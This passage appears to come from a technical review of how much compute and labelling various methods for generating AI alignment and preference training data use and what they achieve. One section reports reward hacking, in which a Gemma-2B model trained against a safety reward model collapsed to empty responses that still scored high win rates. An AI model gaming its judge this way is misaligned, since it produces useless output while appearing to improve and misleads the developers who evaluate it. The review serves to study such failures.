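FastMCTS produced about 70% more correct solutions than rejection sampling in both languages while generating slightly fewer tokens. On the English problems, most of the gain came from a higher success rate per attempt. Sharing text between attempts contributed very little, since it allowed only 10% more attempts. Sharing contributed more on the Chinese problems, where it allowed 38% more attempts and the success rate was 22% higher.

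Continuing from promising partial solutions should raise the success rate, but two other differences could raise it too. One is that FastMCTS put randomly chosen worked examples before each problem to make the solutions more varied. Li and colleagues describe this only for FastMCTS, and they say it increased the number of problems solved at least once. Rejection sampling could use varied examples just as easily.

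The two methods may also differ in how their solutions were checked. For FastMCTS, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked each final answer and the steps before it, because a program that compares answers can reject a correct one in an unusual format. Li and colleagues do not make clear whether the same model checked the solutions from rejection sampling. If only a program did, some of FastMCTS's apparent gain could come from the program wrongly rejecting correct solutions.

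A smaller test held the number of attempts at 25 for each of 300 AIME problems. FastMCTS averaged 7.95 correct solutions, only 10% more than rejection sampling's 7.22, and the two methods solved almost the same share of problems (61.7% and 61.3%). Without its two changes to selection, FastMCTS averaged 7.32 correct solutions and solved 55.9% of problems. Branching alone therefore barely raised the number of correct solutions and left more problems unsolved. The test doesn't count the tokens FastMCTS saves by sharing text, so it understates the gain at equal tokens.

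The token counts in the main comparison also leave out the judge, which is as large as the generator. A complete English solution has about 930 tokens, so reading 33 of them once would add about 30,600 tokens per problem, before the judge writes anything. If both methods need the judge, their totals stay close, at about 57,000 tokens for FastMCTS and 56,000 for rejection sampling. But if a program can replace the judge in rejection sampling, the developer could use those tokens to draw another 30 attempts. That would give 6.92 correct solutions on average, more than the 5.88 from FastMCTS.

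### Why the trained model improved

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the correct English solutions, limiting how many came from each problem. The scores are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks, and the model scored 49.7 before fine-tuning.

| Limit per problem | Examples, rejection sampling | Score | Examples, FastMCTS | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111,000 | 52.4 | 132,000 | 54.8 |
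| 10 | 167,000 | 52.0 | 223,000 | 54.7 |
| 16 | 197,000 | 52.7 | 288,000 | 55.6 |

The FastMCTS abstract reports a larger advantage of 3.9%. This matches the difference between the rejection sampling score of 52.7 and the 56.6 that FastMCTS reached after an extra round of DPO on pairs from its trees. The model trained on rejection sampling did not get a round of DPO, although independent solutions can also provide pairs for it.

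FastMCTS had more training examples at every limit, but size alone doesn't explain its lead. Rejection sampling with 197,000 examples scored 2.1 points below FastMCTS with 132,000. Adding 86,000 examples to the smallest rejection-sampling dataset raised its score by only 0.3 points. The added examples were all further solutions to problems that already had five, so most probably came from easier problems.

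The mix of problems the examples came from is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues sorted the problems by how often rejection sampling solved them, and found that FastMCTS spread its correct solutions more evenly, with more for the hard problems. A developer can do something similar without a tree by stopping early on easy problems and drawing more responses to hard ones. The rejection sampling baseline in the experiment drew the same number of responses to every problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tree is needed.

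Harder prompts don't always make better training data. Kim and colleagues compared training on four-constraint prompts with training on six-constraint prompts, keeping the difference between chosen and rejected responses at three constraints. With rejection sampling, the harder prompts lowered accuracy even on the six-constraint test, from 14.3% to 12.3%. With MCTS, accuracy was almost the same for both, at 14.4% and 14.5%.

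Small benchmarks also exaggerate the gain from FastMCTS. In the first row of the table, its model scored 13.3% on AIME 2024 and the other model scored 6.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. All eight benchmarks count equally in the average, so those two problems account for 0.8 points of the 2.4-point lead. Two more problems on AMC 2023, which has 40 questions, account for another 0.6 points. The average lead on the remaining six benchmarks is 1.3 points. With the Chinese data, the lead on a university entrance exam was one question out of 69 at each of the three limits.

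### Five solutions and the cost of one

Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion about MCTS in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*. They estimated that it used 4.85 times as much compute as plain sampling, and found that it produced worse training data. Their method, Diversified-ThinkSolve (DTS), used 1.03 times as much compute as sampling and produced the best data. In DTS, the model describes five approaches to a problem in a sentence or two each, then writes a solution for each. For a fourth method, they prompted the model to reason and reflect before answering.

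All four methods used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce five solutions per problem. Dokmeci and colleagues kept only problems with two or three correct solutions. They paired the highest-scoring correct solution with the highest-scoring incorrect one and trained the same model on 1,097 to 1,586 pairs.

Their cost estimate counts a whole search for MCTS but only one of the five solutions that sampling and DTS each produce. The sampling figure is 482 tokens, which covers the prompt and one solution. The MCTS figure is 2,336 tokens, which covers the eight model calls in a search. According to the description, that one search supplies all five solutions. The estimate also leaves out the text that the model reads during the search.

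The next table counts five solutions for every method. It adds a 118-token prompt, the same length as the sampling prompt, to each MCTS call, but leaves out any partial solutions that later calls process again. The last columns show the compute used per pair that passed the filter and the best scores after training.

| Method | Published cost multiple | Tokens for five solutions | Problems that gave a pair | Tokens per pair | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
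|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1.00 | 2,410 | 30.4% | 7,900 | 80.7% | 52.2% |
| DTS | 1.03 | 1,887 | 17.2% | 10,900 | 83.2% | 52.4% |
| Reasoning and reflection | 1.99 | 4,800 | 17.9% | 26,800 | 77.6% | 51.2% |
| MCTS | 4.85 | 3,280 | 22.8% | 14,400 | 79.0% | 50.8% |

By this count, MCTS uses about 1.4 times as much compute per problem as sampling, and DTS uses less than sampling. Sampling uses the least compute per usable pair because more of its problems passed the filter.

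Even this count leaves out most of the arithmetic, because it excludes the 70-billion-parameter verifier that scored the solutions. Reading five sampled solutions of 364 tokens each, once, takes the verifier as much arithmetic as the 8-billion-parameter generator uses for about 15,900 tokens. With that reading included, a pair takes the equivalent of about 60,000 generator tokens for sampling, 69,000 for DTS and 71,000 for MCTS. The largest total is about 1.2 times the smallest, compared with the published multiple of 4.85.

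The training results are also less decisive than they look. Dokmeci and colleagues ran 76 training runs of five epochs each and reported the best benchmark scores they found, which favours lucky results. DTS and sampling differ by one question on MATH-500. DTS's lead on GSM8K is more convincing, at about 33 questions out of 1,319, but it disappeared when the prompt included five worked examples. In that test, sampling reached 86.0%, DTS 85.8% and MCTS 85.3%.

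The experiment was a weak test of MCTS. The search used the software's default settings, which ran two simulations per problem and looked one step ahead. The researchers also paired its complete solutions by score, without using the values of individual steps. However, when one of the training methods, SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model), was applied to the MCTS data, accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed to about 9% by the third epoch.

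### Branching while an agent trains

In reinforcement learning, the model generates new training data throughout the run, so any saving recurs at every step. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested tree rollouts with agents that answer questions using a search engine. Each attempt repeats a cycle of reasoning, searching and reading the results, so attempts that share a beginning save searches as well as tokens.

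The baseline, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), draws a group of independent attempts at each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Every step of an attempt gets the same credit, including a good search in an attempt that later goes wrong.

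The tree version starts with M complete attempts. In each of L rounds, it picks N random steps in each attempt's tree and continues from them to a new answer. A random step lies halfway through an attempt on average, so a continuation costs about half as much as a complete attempt. If B is the cost of a complete attempt, then

$$\text{attempts} = M(1+LN), \qquad \text{expected cost} = MB\left(1+\frac{LN}{2}\right)$$

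The paper's compute formula is missing the factor M in its second term, but the experiments' budgets fit the version above. With M = 2, N = 2 and L = 1, tree search produces six attempts with the compute needed for four.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over four tests whose questions require several searches. For the two larger budgets, it gives the accuracy of the best tree layout that Ji and colleagues tried.

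| Budget, in complete attempts per question | Independent attempts | Tree | Attempts in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% | 3 |
| 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% | 6 |
| 8 | 31.4% | 36.4% | 14 |
| 16 | 33.9% | 37.3% | 24 |

The tree with a budget of 4 did better than independent attempts with a budget of 16. These budgets are expected values, and actual use probably differed, because agents trained with the tree learned to make 3.0 searches per question instead of 2.4. That 25% increase is far too small to account for a fourfold difference in budget.

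Ji and colleagues also separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of branching. With a budget of 4, they first gave the tree's six attempts ordinary GRPO credit, which compares each attempt with the whole group. Accuracy rose from 31.8% to 33.8%. They then added a second comparison among attempts from the same tree, and accuracy rose to 36.8%. With a budget of 8, the two gains were again 2.0 and 3.0 points. Getting more attempts from the same budget therefore accounts for about two fifths of the improvement, and credit based on shared beginnings accounts for the rest.

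The comparison within a tree works much like DPO on sibling responses. Ji and colleagues show that, if each continuation either succeeds or fails, both methods update the model in the direction

$$w\,\big(\nabla\log p_{\text{win}}-\nabla\log p_{\text{loss}}\big)$$

where p_win and p_loss are the probabilities of the successful and failed continuations after the fork, the gradient ∇ gives the change in parameters that would raise each log-probability fastest, and only the weight w differs between the methods. The shared beginning largely cancels out, as it does in DPO. But a small tree gives a poor estimate of the average reward. With only three attempts per tree, training collapsed when it relied on this comparison alone.

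The benefit varied between models and tasks. For Qwen2.5-14B, tree training raised average accuracy on the same four tests from 41.8% to 45.3%. GSPO, another reinforcement learning method that uses independent attempts, reached 44.2%, so changing the training method gave most of that gain without a tree. On questions that usually need a single search, the tree's lead with the 3B model shrank from 3.2 points at the smallest budget to 0.5 at the largest. Attempts at these questions take only about two steps, so they have little to share.

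This tree picks its branching points at random and uses no process reward model, step values or rule for choosing promising branches, so the gains come from forking alone. Someone making DPO data could similarly cut a finished response at a random point and generate a second ending. The two responses would share a beginning and require generating about 1.5 response-lengths instead of 2, though a verifier would still have to find one ending better than the other. Comparing such pairs with pairs from a full MCTS, at equal total compute, would show whether the search itself adds anything.

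## Training experiments on refinement, pair selection and exploration

Plain sampling produces no training pair for a problem if every attempt fails, no matter how many attempts the developer draws. Instead of drawing more, the developer can have the model repair a failed attempt, choose more carefully which pairs to label, or train a second model to look for unfamiliar responses. Each method uses less of one resource but more of another.

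### Repairing failed solutions

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a repair method called PACE on mathematics problems. The model first writes two solutions. If both are correct, PACE drops the problem. If only one is correct, the two form an ordinary preference pair. If both are wrong, the model reads one of them together with the correct answer, looks for where the reasoning went wrong, and writes a corrected solution.

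A model that has been given the answer can attach it to bad reasoning. The program therefore deletes the final answer from the correction and has the model work it out again from the remaining steps. If the model reaches the correct answer, the program uses the correction as the chosen response and the failed solution as the rejected one.

Repairs raised the average score only when combined with this check. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 22.2% on five mathematics benchmarks after training with PACE, 21.7% after training on two samples with no repairs, and 21.0% after training with repairs but no check.

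Rao and colleagues say that PACE uses about a fifth of the compute of sampling sixteen solutions, based on the number of solutions generated. PACE generates two solutions per problem and a third if both fail, so sampling sixteen generates at least 5.3 times as many. This count excludes the compute used for the check and for reading a failed solution before repairing it. However, measured processing times for the whole workflow give similar ratios of 4.2 to 5.2.

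The figure is therefore sound, but sixteen samples is the wrong baseline for judging the repairs. The table also includes two samples without repairs. Times are relative, and scores are averages over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Score, two samples | Score, sixteen samples | Score, PACE | Time, two samples | Time, sixteen samples | Time, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 | 20.7 | 22.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
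| Qwen3-4B | 56.7 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 57.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 1.7 |

Most of the saving comes from drawing two samples instead of sixteen, which a developer can do without any repairs. For about the same processing time, the repairs added 0.5 to 0.9 points, and the reported spreads are 0.2 to 0.7 points. For Qwen3-4B, four samples without repairs also scored 57.5 and took 1.2 units of time. The times exclude training, and PACE produced 10,717 training pairs for that model, compared with 3,479 from two samples.

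When Rao and colleagues trained Llama on 5,000 pairs from each method, PACE scored 21.9%, while sampling scored 21.3% or 21.4%, whether it drew two or sixteen solutions per problem. PACE's repaired pairs seem slightly better as training data, and drawing more solutions made almost no difference to the quality of the sampled pairs.

More samples did help the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B when it answered without a long chain of thought. Its score rose steadily from 33.7% with two samples to 36.3% with sixteen, while PACE reached only 34.1%. With a long chain of thought, PACE scored 40.6%, the same as eight samples gave and three points more than two gave. Results outside training are also mixed. *REPOT* (2026) tests a method that keeps the working part of a failed program and rewrites the rest. It reports that, on the same budget, this recovered more failures than a fresh attempt with a Gemini model,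 about as many with Claude, and fewer with two GPT configurations.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Repairs and sampling both depend on the true answers. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of these answers with "0" and trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds. The last column shows how often the model produced a solution that matched a false answer.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Matched a false answer |
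|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Sixteen samples | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
| PACE | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 4.9% |

Chance alone could explain the gap between two and sixteen samples in the last column. If each solution has a 2% chance of ending in 0, the chance that at least one does is 4% with two solutions and 28% with sixteen. Training then rewards those wrong solutions. PACE draws only two solutions, and its check rejects most repairs meant to justify a false 0.

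PACE finished 1.3 points ahead of the sixteen-sample method, but that method had scored 20.8% one round earlier, higher than PACE scored in any round. A developer who kept the best checkpoint would have saved compute by using PACE but not gained accuracy.

The two-sample baseline did far worse with false labels than with clean ones, although its samples matched the false answers least often. Rao and colleagues blame a shortage of training pairs. That explanation is doubtful, because PACE lost a larger share of its pairs to the false labels (13.7%) than this baseline did (11.8%). Repairs may well help more when labels are noisy, but the results include no measure of spread, and one unlucky run could explain the difference.

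Real verifiers make subtler mistakes, such as accepting a correct answer that follows from wrong reasoning. Rao and colleagues had people recheck accepted solutions. For problems that took two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, the reviewers judged 28% of the accepted solutions to be wrong. The share was 35% for problems that took three or four attempts and 49% for those that took five to eight.

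The earlier formula for a flawed verifier predicts this trend. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. If it accepts half of all solutions to a problem, about 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. If it accepts only one in sixteen, about 79% of the accepted ones are wrong. The extra problems that a large sampling budget adds to the dataset therefore have the least reliable labels.

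### Tree search over rewrites

In *SPaR*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) repaired responses to instructions with several constraints. One of their prompts is to write a story that ends with a particular sentence. Two independent responses might retell *Little Red Riding Hood* and *Hansel and Gretel*, and would then differ mainly in plot. A rewrite of one response can keep its plot and change only the ending.

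Each node in SPaR's search tree is a complete response, whereas the earlier tree searches branched from partial ones. A model called the refiner judges a response and, if it fails, writes several new versions. It judges and rewrites these until one passes. The original failed response and the successful rewrite form a preference pair.

Cheng and colleagues compared ways of repairing 200 failed responses. Every method in the table except the single rewrite had the same inference budget, though the paper does not give the budget's unit. The percentages are the share of repairs the judge accepted.

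| Method | GPT-4o as judge | SPaR's own refiner as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 69.5% | 65.0% |
| Best of N rewrites | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Repeated rewriting | 71.0% | 82.0% |
| Breadth-first tree search | 79.0% | 90.5% |
| Depth-first tree search | 79.0% | 90.0% |

Tree search beat best-of-N by five points, or ten responses, with GPT-4o as judge, which is encouraging but could be chance. The lead doubled with the refiner as judge, but that is a poor test because the search looks for responses that the refiner rates highly.

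The training results point in the same direction, but the experiments did not equalize compute. After three rounds, the trained Llama-3-8B met every constraint in 78.0% of IFEval prompts. Leaving out tree search lowered this to 76.0%, a difference of about eleven prompts, and leaving out refinement altogether lowered it to 75.4%. Cheng and colleagues note that the version without tree search may have had fewer pairs and fewer difficult ones, so the drop may reflect the amount of data.

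SPaR's searches used well below the maximum compute, expanding an average of 3.7 nodes out of a possible 15. Judging probably used more compute than rewriting. The refiner judged each response five times and took a majority vote, but on LLMBar, a test of judging ability, this was less than one point more accurate than a single judgement. A developer could probably use one judgement instead of five and lose very little.

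### What best-of-N pairs teach

A developer can also change which responses to pair, without repairing them. The usual method is to draw N responses, label the best one as chosen, and label either a random one or the worst as rejected.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs given unlimited data. The result is simplest if the rejected response is a separate random draw. The learned reward of a response y is then the logarithm of how much more often y appears as the best of N than as an ordinary response. If each single response is rare, this is approximately

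$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

where F(y) is the share of the generator's responses that score lower than y. The reward model therefore learns the correct ranking. But the size of each gap depends only on how the generator's responses rank, and a response that is far better than the one just below it gets no extra credit for that.

With N = 8, the learned reward gap between a response at the 50th percentile and one at the 90th is 7 × log(0.9/0.5), or 4.1. The gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles is only 0.7, which corresponds to a preference of about 66% for the better response. The reward model can therefore reject mediocre responses well, but it barely separates good responses from excellent ones.

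If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N, log F(y) becomes log(F(y)/(1 − F(y))). The two gaps are then 15.4 and 16.8, so the model separates excellent responses from good ones just as sharply. In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same set as the chosen one, so these formulas are not exact. Pukdee and colleagues prove that they become good approximations as N grows, and do so much faster for best-against-worst pairs. DPO uses a loss of the same form, so similar targets should apply to it.

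A large N makes the gaps between chosen and rejected responses wider and easier to learn. When data is limited, however, it leaves few pairs that compare middling responses with each other, because the chosen responses all come from the top of the range. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generation is the bottleneck. A budget of 64 responses gives 32 pairs with N = 2 but only eight with N = 8.

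That advice counts finding the best of N responses as one label. A reward model can find the best response with little compute, but a person who compares two responses at a time needs at least seven comparisons to find the best of eight. With human labelers, a large N therefore loses most of its advantage when labels are scarce.

### Which pairs to send for labelling

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, assume that labels are expensive and generation is cheap. They generate many responses per prompt and label only a few of the possible pairs (eight responses give 28 pairs). They prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained model falls short of the best possible one. Both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through a single matrix, which measures how well the labels determine the parameters that matter for the final model.

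If annotators prefer one response with probability p, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.09 for a pair on which 90% of annotators agree. A label also adds less information if other labelled pairs already provide it.

This seems to conflict with the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, in which wide gaps help, but the two analyses assume different annotators. Pukdee and colleagues assume one who always picks the better response, while Han and colleagues assume annotators who disagree more often about close pairs.

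In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's data for helpful and harmless assistants, Han and colleagues' selection method produced better models than common selection rules for the same number of labels. However, the comparison allows generation compute to increase. Drawing eight responses per prompt instead of two takes four times as much generation compute, which is sensible if a person does the labelling but less so if the labels come from a small reward model.

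### Random pairs against selected pairs

A developer can also choose pairs during training, using the current model to decide which would be most useful. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares one such method with random choice. The method first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks from those the pairs with the largest difference in DPO gain, the change in log-probability since the start of training. The selection method and random choice had the same number of labels and training steps.

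The table shows how much selection changed the win rate on harmlessness prompts, in percentage points. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. Each figure is the difference between two averages, each taken over three runs.

| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a safety reward model | +1.2 | +0.3 | +21.0 |
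| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | +22.8 | −1.2 | +18.5 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | −4.4 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −7.0 | −18.7 | −3.4 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that selection gives a negligible gain in win rate. The three large gains in the table all occurred where training on random pairs sometimes collapsed. In the other nine cases, selection was on average 3.7 points worse than random choice. Random choice also did better on helpfulness prompts with Llama and DeBERTa, at 96.1% against 91.5%. It remained competitive on general instructions, where Qwen2.5-7B trained with GPT-5 models as judges.

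A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took 20.2 times as long with selection as with random choice (181 seconds versus 9 on one H200). In the same time, random choice could have used about twenty times as many pairs, provided that the developer could get them labelled. That is easy with a reward model as judge. Labels from human annotators might cost more than the extra three minutes of GPU time, in which case even a small benefit would make selection worthwhile.

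The selection rule itself may be part of the problem. It favours pairs whose two responses the model already rates very differently, and if those ratings are right, the labels are easy to predict. Han and colleagues' criterion would usually give such pairs less weight. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

The one clear benefit of selection was that it prevented collapse in Gemma-2B. With Beaver as judge, random pairs lowered the model's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 9.6 points, while selected pairs left it unchanged. With DeBERTa as judge, the loss was 12.4 points for random pairs and 0.4 for selected pairs. Llama-3.2-3B shows the same pattern with DeBERTa, with losses of 11.5 and 0.9 points, although Oh and colleagues describe the effect as much smaller for that model.

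The standard deviations for random pairs in these cases are 14 to 16 points, about what would result if one run in three collapsed. Testing general ability during training and restarting a failed run might therefore protect the model as well as pair selection does. Even two restarts would take much less time than selection.

### A high win rate with empty responses

Win rates can hide such a collapse. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 training steps and to 4 after 300. From step 500 on, all sixteen sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. An empty response contains nothing harmful, which is presumably why a safety reward model scored it well.

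Other failed models did produce text. A Llama model trained with DeBERTa, for example, answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about a rigged election. Less extreme failures are harder to notice. Training on random pairs with DeBERTa gave Qwen3-1.7B a win rate of 97.9% but lowered its general accuracy by 5.3 points. With Skywork as judge, the win rate was only 60.9%, but general accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Win rates from different judges are not on the same scale, and a developer who compared them directly would pick the model that lost general accuracy.

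The underlying problem is that the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the result. Training teaches the model to produce whatever that judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. A separate judge helps, but two judges can share a weakness, such as a bias toward long responses.

Tests that a program can score are a useful safeguard because they can reveal damage from training. Cheng and colleagues found that SPaR raised Llama-3-8B's average on four general benchmarks from 67.6% to 69.2%. Rao and colleagues report a rise from 53.5% to 55.2% on a different set of benchmarks after training with PACE. Such tests can't show that a model has become kinder or more honest, so evidence about alignment data also needs measures of those traits, taken at the same checkpoint.

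### Paying for exploration

When a model generates its own training pairs, the pairs mostly compare responses it already tends to write, and it may never produce a much better kind of response. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called DENPO.

DENPO's main baseline, INPO, trains the model in each round to win comparisons against its previous version. INPO does not assume that a single score can rank all responses, because people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. DENPO adds a second model, the explorer, which writes one of the two candidates in each pair. The explorer learns to favour the responses whose probability rose most in the main model's latest update, and this training requires no new labels. DENPO's loss also includes a term that keeps the main model close to its own recent responses,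 so that large updates do less damage.

Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts in each and a Skywork reward model as judge. They report the costs separately:

| Cost | INPO | DENPO | DENPO relative to INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Preference queries per prompt | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Generated tokens per round | 54 million | 68 million | 1.3 |
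| Hours per round on eight H100s | 0.90 | 1.99 | 2.2 |
| GPU-hours per round | 7.2 | 15.9 | 2.2 |
| Training stages per round | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Parameter updates per round | 109 | 311 | 2.9 |

DENPO appears to use slightly fewer preference queries than INPO but to take more than twice as long to run, largely because it trains two models. The next table gives results for the best settings of each method. The AlpacaEval columns are win rates corrected for response length, MT-Bench is a score out of 10, and Arena-Hard is a win rate against an older GPT-4.

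| Model | GPU-hours | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o mini as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, three rounds (mean of three runs) | 21.5 | 53.7% | 45.8% | 6.99 | 50.8% |
| DENPO, two rounds (mean of three runs) | 31.3 | 56.2% | 46.9% | 7.03 | 53.0% |
| DENPO, three rounds (mean of three runs) | 47.9 | 58.3% | 47.9% | 7.04 | 55.1% |
| INPO, six rounds (one run) | 45.9 | 45.6% | 37.8% | 6.66 | 33.8% |
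| INPO, best earlier checkpoint (same run) | under 45.9 | 54.0% | 45.2% | 7.08 | 51.8% |
| DENPO, three rounds (one run) | 47.9 | 57.9% | 46.5% | 7.08 | 54.0% |

DENPO still leads INPO when compute is counted in responses, queries or tokens. DENPO used 320,000 responses, 320,000 queries and about 136 million tokens over two rounds. INPO used 480,000 responses, 600,000 queries and about 162 million tokens over three rounds and scored lower on all four measures.

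DENPO's advantage is less certain when the methods are compared at similar running time. Nan and colleagues ran INPO for six rounds, which took about as many GPU-hours as three rounds of DENPO and the same number of training stages. INPO got much worse with the extra training, so comparing DENPO with INPO's final model would be unfair to INPO. DENPO scored 3.8 points higher than INPO's best earlier checkpoint on the first AlpacaEval measure, 1.2 higher on the second and 2.2 higher on Arena-Hard, and the two tied on MT-Bench. These figures come from one run, and only the 3.8-point lead is clearly larger than the usual variation between DENPO's runs.

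DENPO made more parameter updates than even the six-round INPO run, 934 against 658. After two rounds, DENPO had made 621 updates and was still 3.4 points ahead of INPO's best checkpoint on the first AlpacaEval measure, but its lead on the other two win rates was 0.6 points or less.

With a small compute budget, INPO is the better choice. After one round, DENPO had used 2.2 times as many GPU-hours and trailed INPO on both AlpacaEval measures. All four scores come from GPT judges, which are independent of the reward model used in training, but the scores might not reveal a loss of general ability.

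DENPO's lead also depends on the step size, which controls how far each update moves the model. At the default step size, INPO was slightly ahead on all four measures. DENPO did best with steps eight times as large, but INPO scored below the untrained model at that size. The comparison is fair in that both methods had the same four step sizes available. But INPO did best at the smallest of these, so an even smaller one might have suited it better.

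DENPO's tolerance of large steps may come from the term that keeps the model close to its recent responses, rather than from the explorer. That term is designed for this purpose and needs no second model. If it produces most of the gain, a developer could leave out the explorer and avoid much of the extra running time. Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can need exponentially many samples when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, and that an ideal explorer avoids this. The proof doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't cover the approximation DENPO uses to reduce compute.

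## Whole-pipeline budgets: generator size, labels, training and reuse

Nan and colleagues published the cost of training DENPO alongside the cost of its data, which few papers do. The total cost of training on alignment data has at least five parts:

$$C = C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{label}} + C_{\text{select}} + R\,C_{\text{train}}$$

The terms are the costs of writing responses, scoring them with a program or model, paying people for judgements, choosing examples from a larger pool, and training once on the result. R is the number of training runs that use the same data. Because labels are paid for in money, a total that includes them must also be in money. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a maintenance term to its version for work such as rescoring the data when the model or task changes.

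Most comparisons hold only one or two of these terms equal. Miyamoto and colleagues equalize generation, Kim and colleagues equalize training, and Han and colleagues equalize labels.

### Fifty thousand pairs

One pass of DPO training on 50,000 preference pairs, each with two 500-token sequences, takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, a rule that Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, adopt from Kaplan and colleagues. DPO's frozen reference model processes the same tokens, which adds 2 more. The total is 8 FLOPs per parameter per token × 8 billion parameters × 50 million tokens.

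Making the pairs takes more compute than that. In the earlier example, best-of-8 used 117 trillion FLOPs per prompt, and beam search used 232 trillion when the reward model reprocessed everything. With one pair per prompt, the totals are 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for best-of-8 and 11.6 × 10¹⁸ for beam search.

Now suppose that a person also has to confirm each pair, at $1.30 per pair. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that price in *Human or Synthetic?* from the reported cost of an earlier dataset. Suppose also that a chip with a peak of 800 trillion FLOPs per second rents for $4 an hour and runs at 10% of its peak when making pairs and 40% when training. Making the pairs then costs $81 with best-of-8 and $161 with beam search, one training run costs $11, and the labels cost $65,000.

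| Costs included | Best-of-8 | Beam search | Ratio | Best-of-8 pairs for the price of 50,000 from beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation and checking | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 11.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1.99 | 99,300 |
| The same, plus one training run | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 14.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1.64 | 81,900 |
| The same, plus ten training runs | 37.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 43.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1.15 | 57,600 |
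| One training run and a human label per pair | $65,092 | $65,172 | 1.001 | 50,060 |

The last column gives the number of best-of-8 pairs that would take the same compute as 50,000 beam search pairs. When an experiment trains once on 50,000 pairs from each method, beam search uses 64% more compute, and the extra would be enough for another 31,900 best-of-8 pairs. If the reward model reuses its stored results, the two methods use the same compute, so the last column would be 50,000 in every row.

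A developer trying several learning rates could realistically do ten runs on one dataset. Storing the reference model's probabilities after the first run reduces the compute for all ten from 32 × 10¹⁸ to about 25 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Methods that generate new pairs after every update can't save compute this way, because each batch of data is used in only one run.

With human labels, the choice between the two methods barely affects the budget. Beam search costs an extra $80, the price of 62 labels, so even a tiny improvement in the pairs would justify it. But if people also had to score the unfinished branches, 32 judgements at the same price would cost $41.60 per prompt.

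### Three solutions from a small model or one from a large one

The generator's size affects generation cost as much as the number of samples does. In 2024, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should sample from a strong model or take more samples from a weaker one. If both write solutions of the same length, equal FLOPs allow

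$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\,S_{\text{strong}}$$

where S is the number of solutions per problem and P the number of parameters. Gemma2-9B could therefore write three solutions for every one from Gemma2-27B. Bansal and colleagues compared 3 with 1 and 30 with 10, kept the solutions whose final answers were correct, and fine-tuned three models on each dataset for the same number of steps.

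On MATH, the smaller generator's coverage was 11% higher at the low budget and 6% higher at the high one. It also produced 86% and 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem, respectively. But its false positive rate was 7% higher, meaning that more of its solutions reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. That difference is uncertain because people checked only 50 solutions from each model, though a Gemini model's ratings of 500 solutions showed a similar pattern.

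All three models did better on MATH when trained on data from the smaller generator than on data from the larger one. The table gives the relative gains.

| Model trained | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% |
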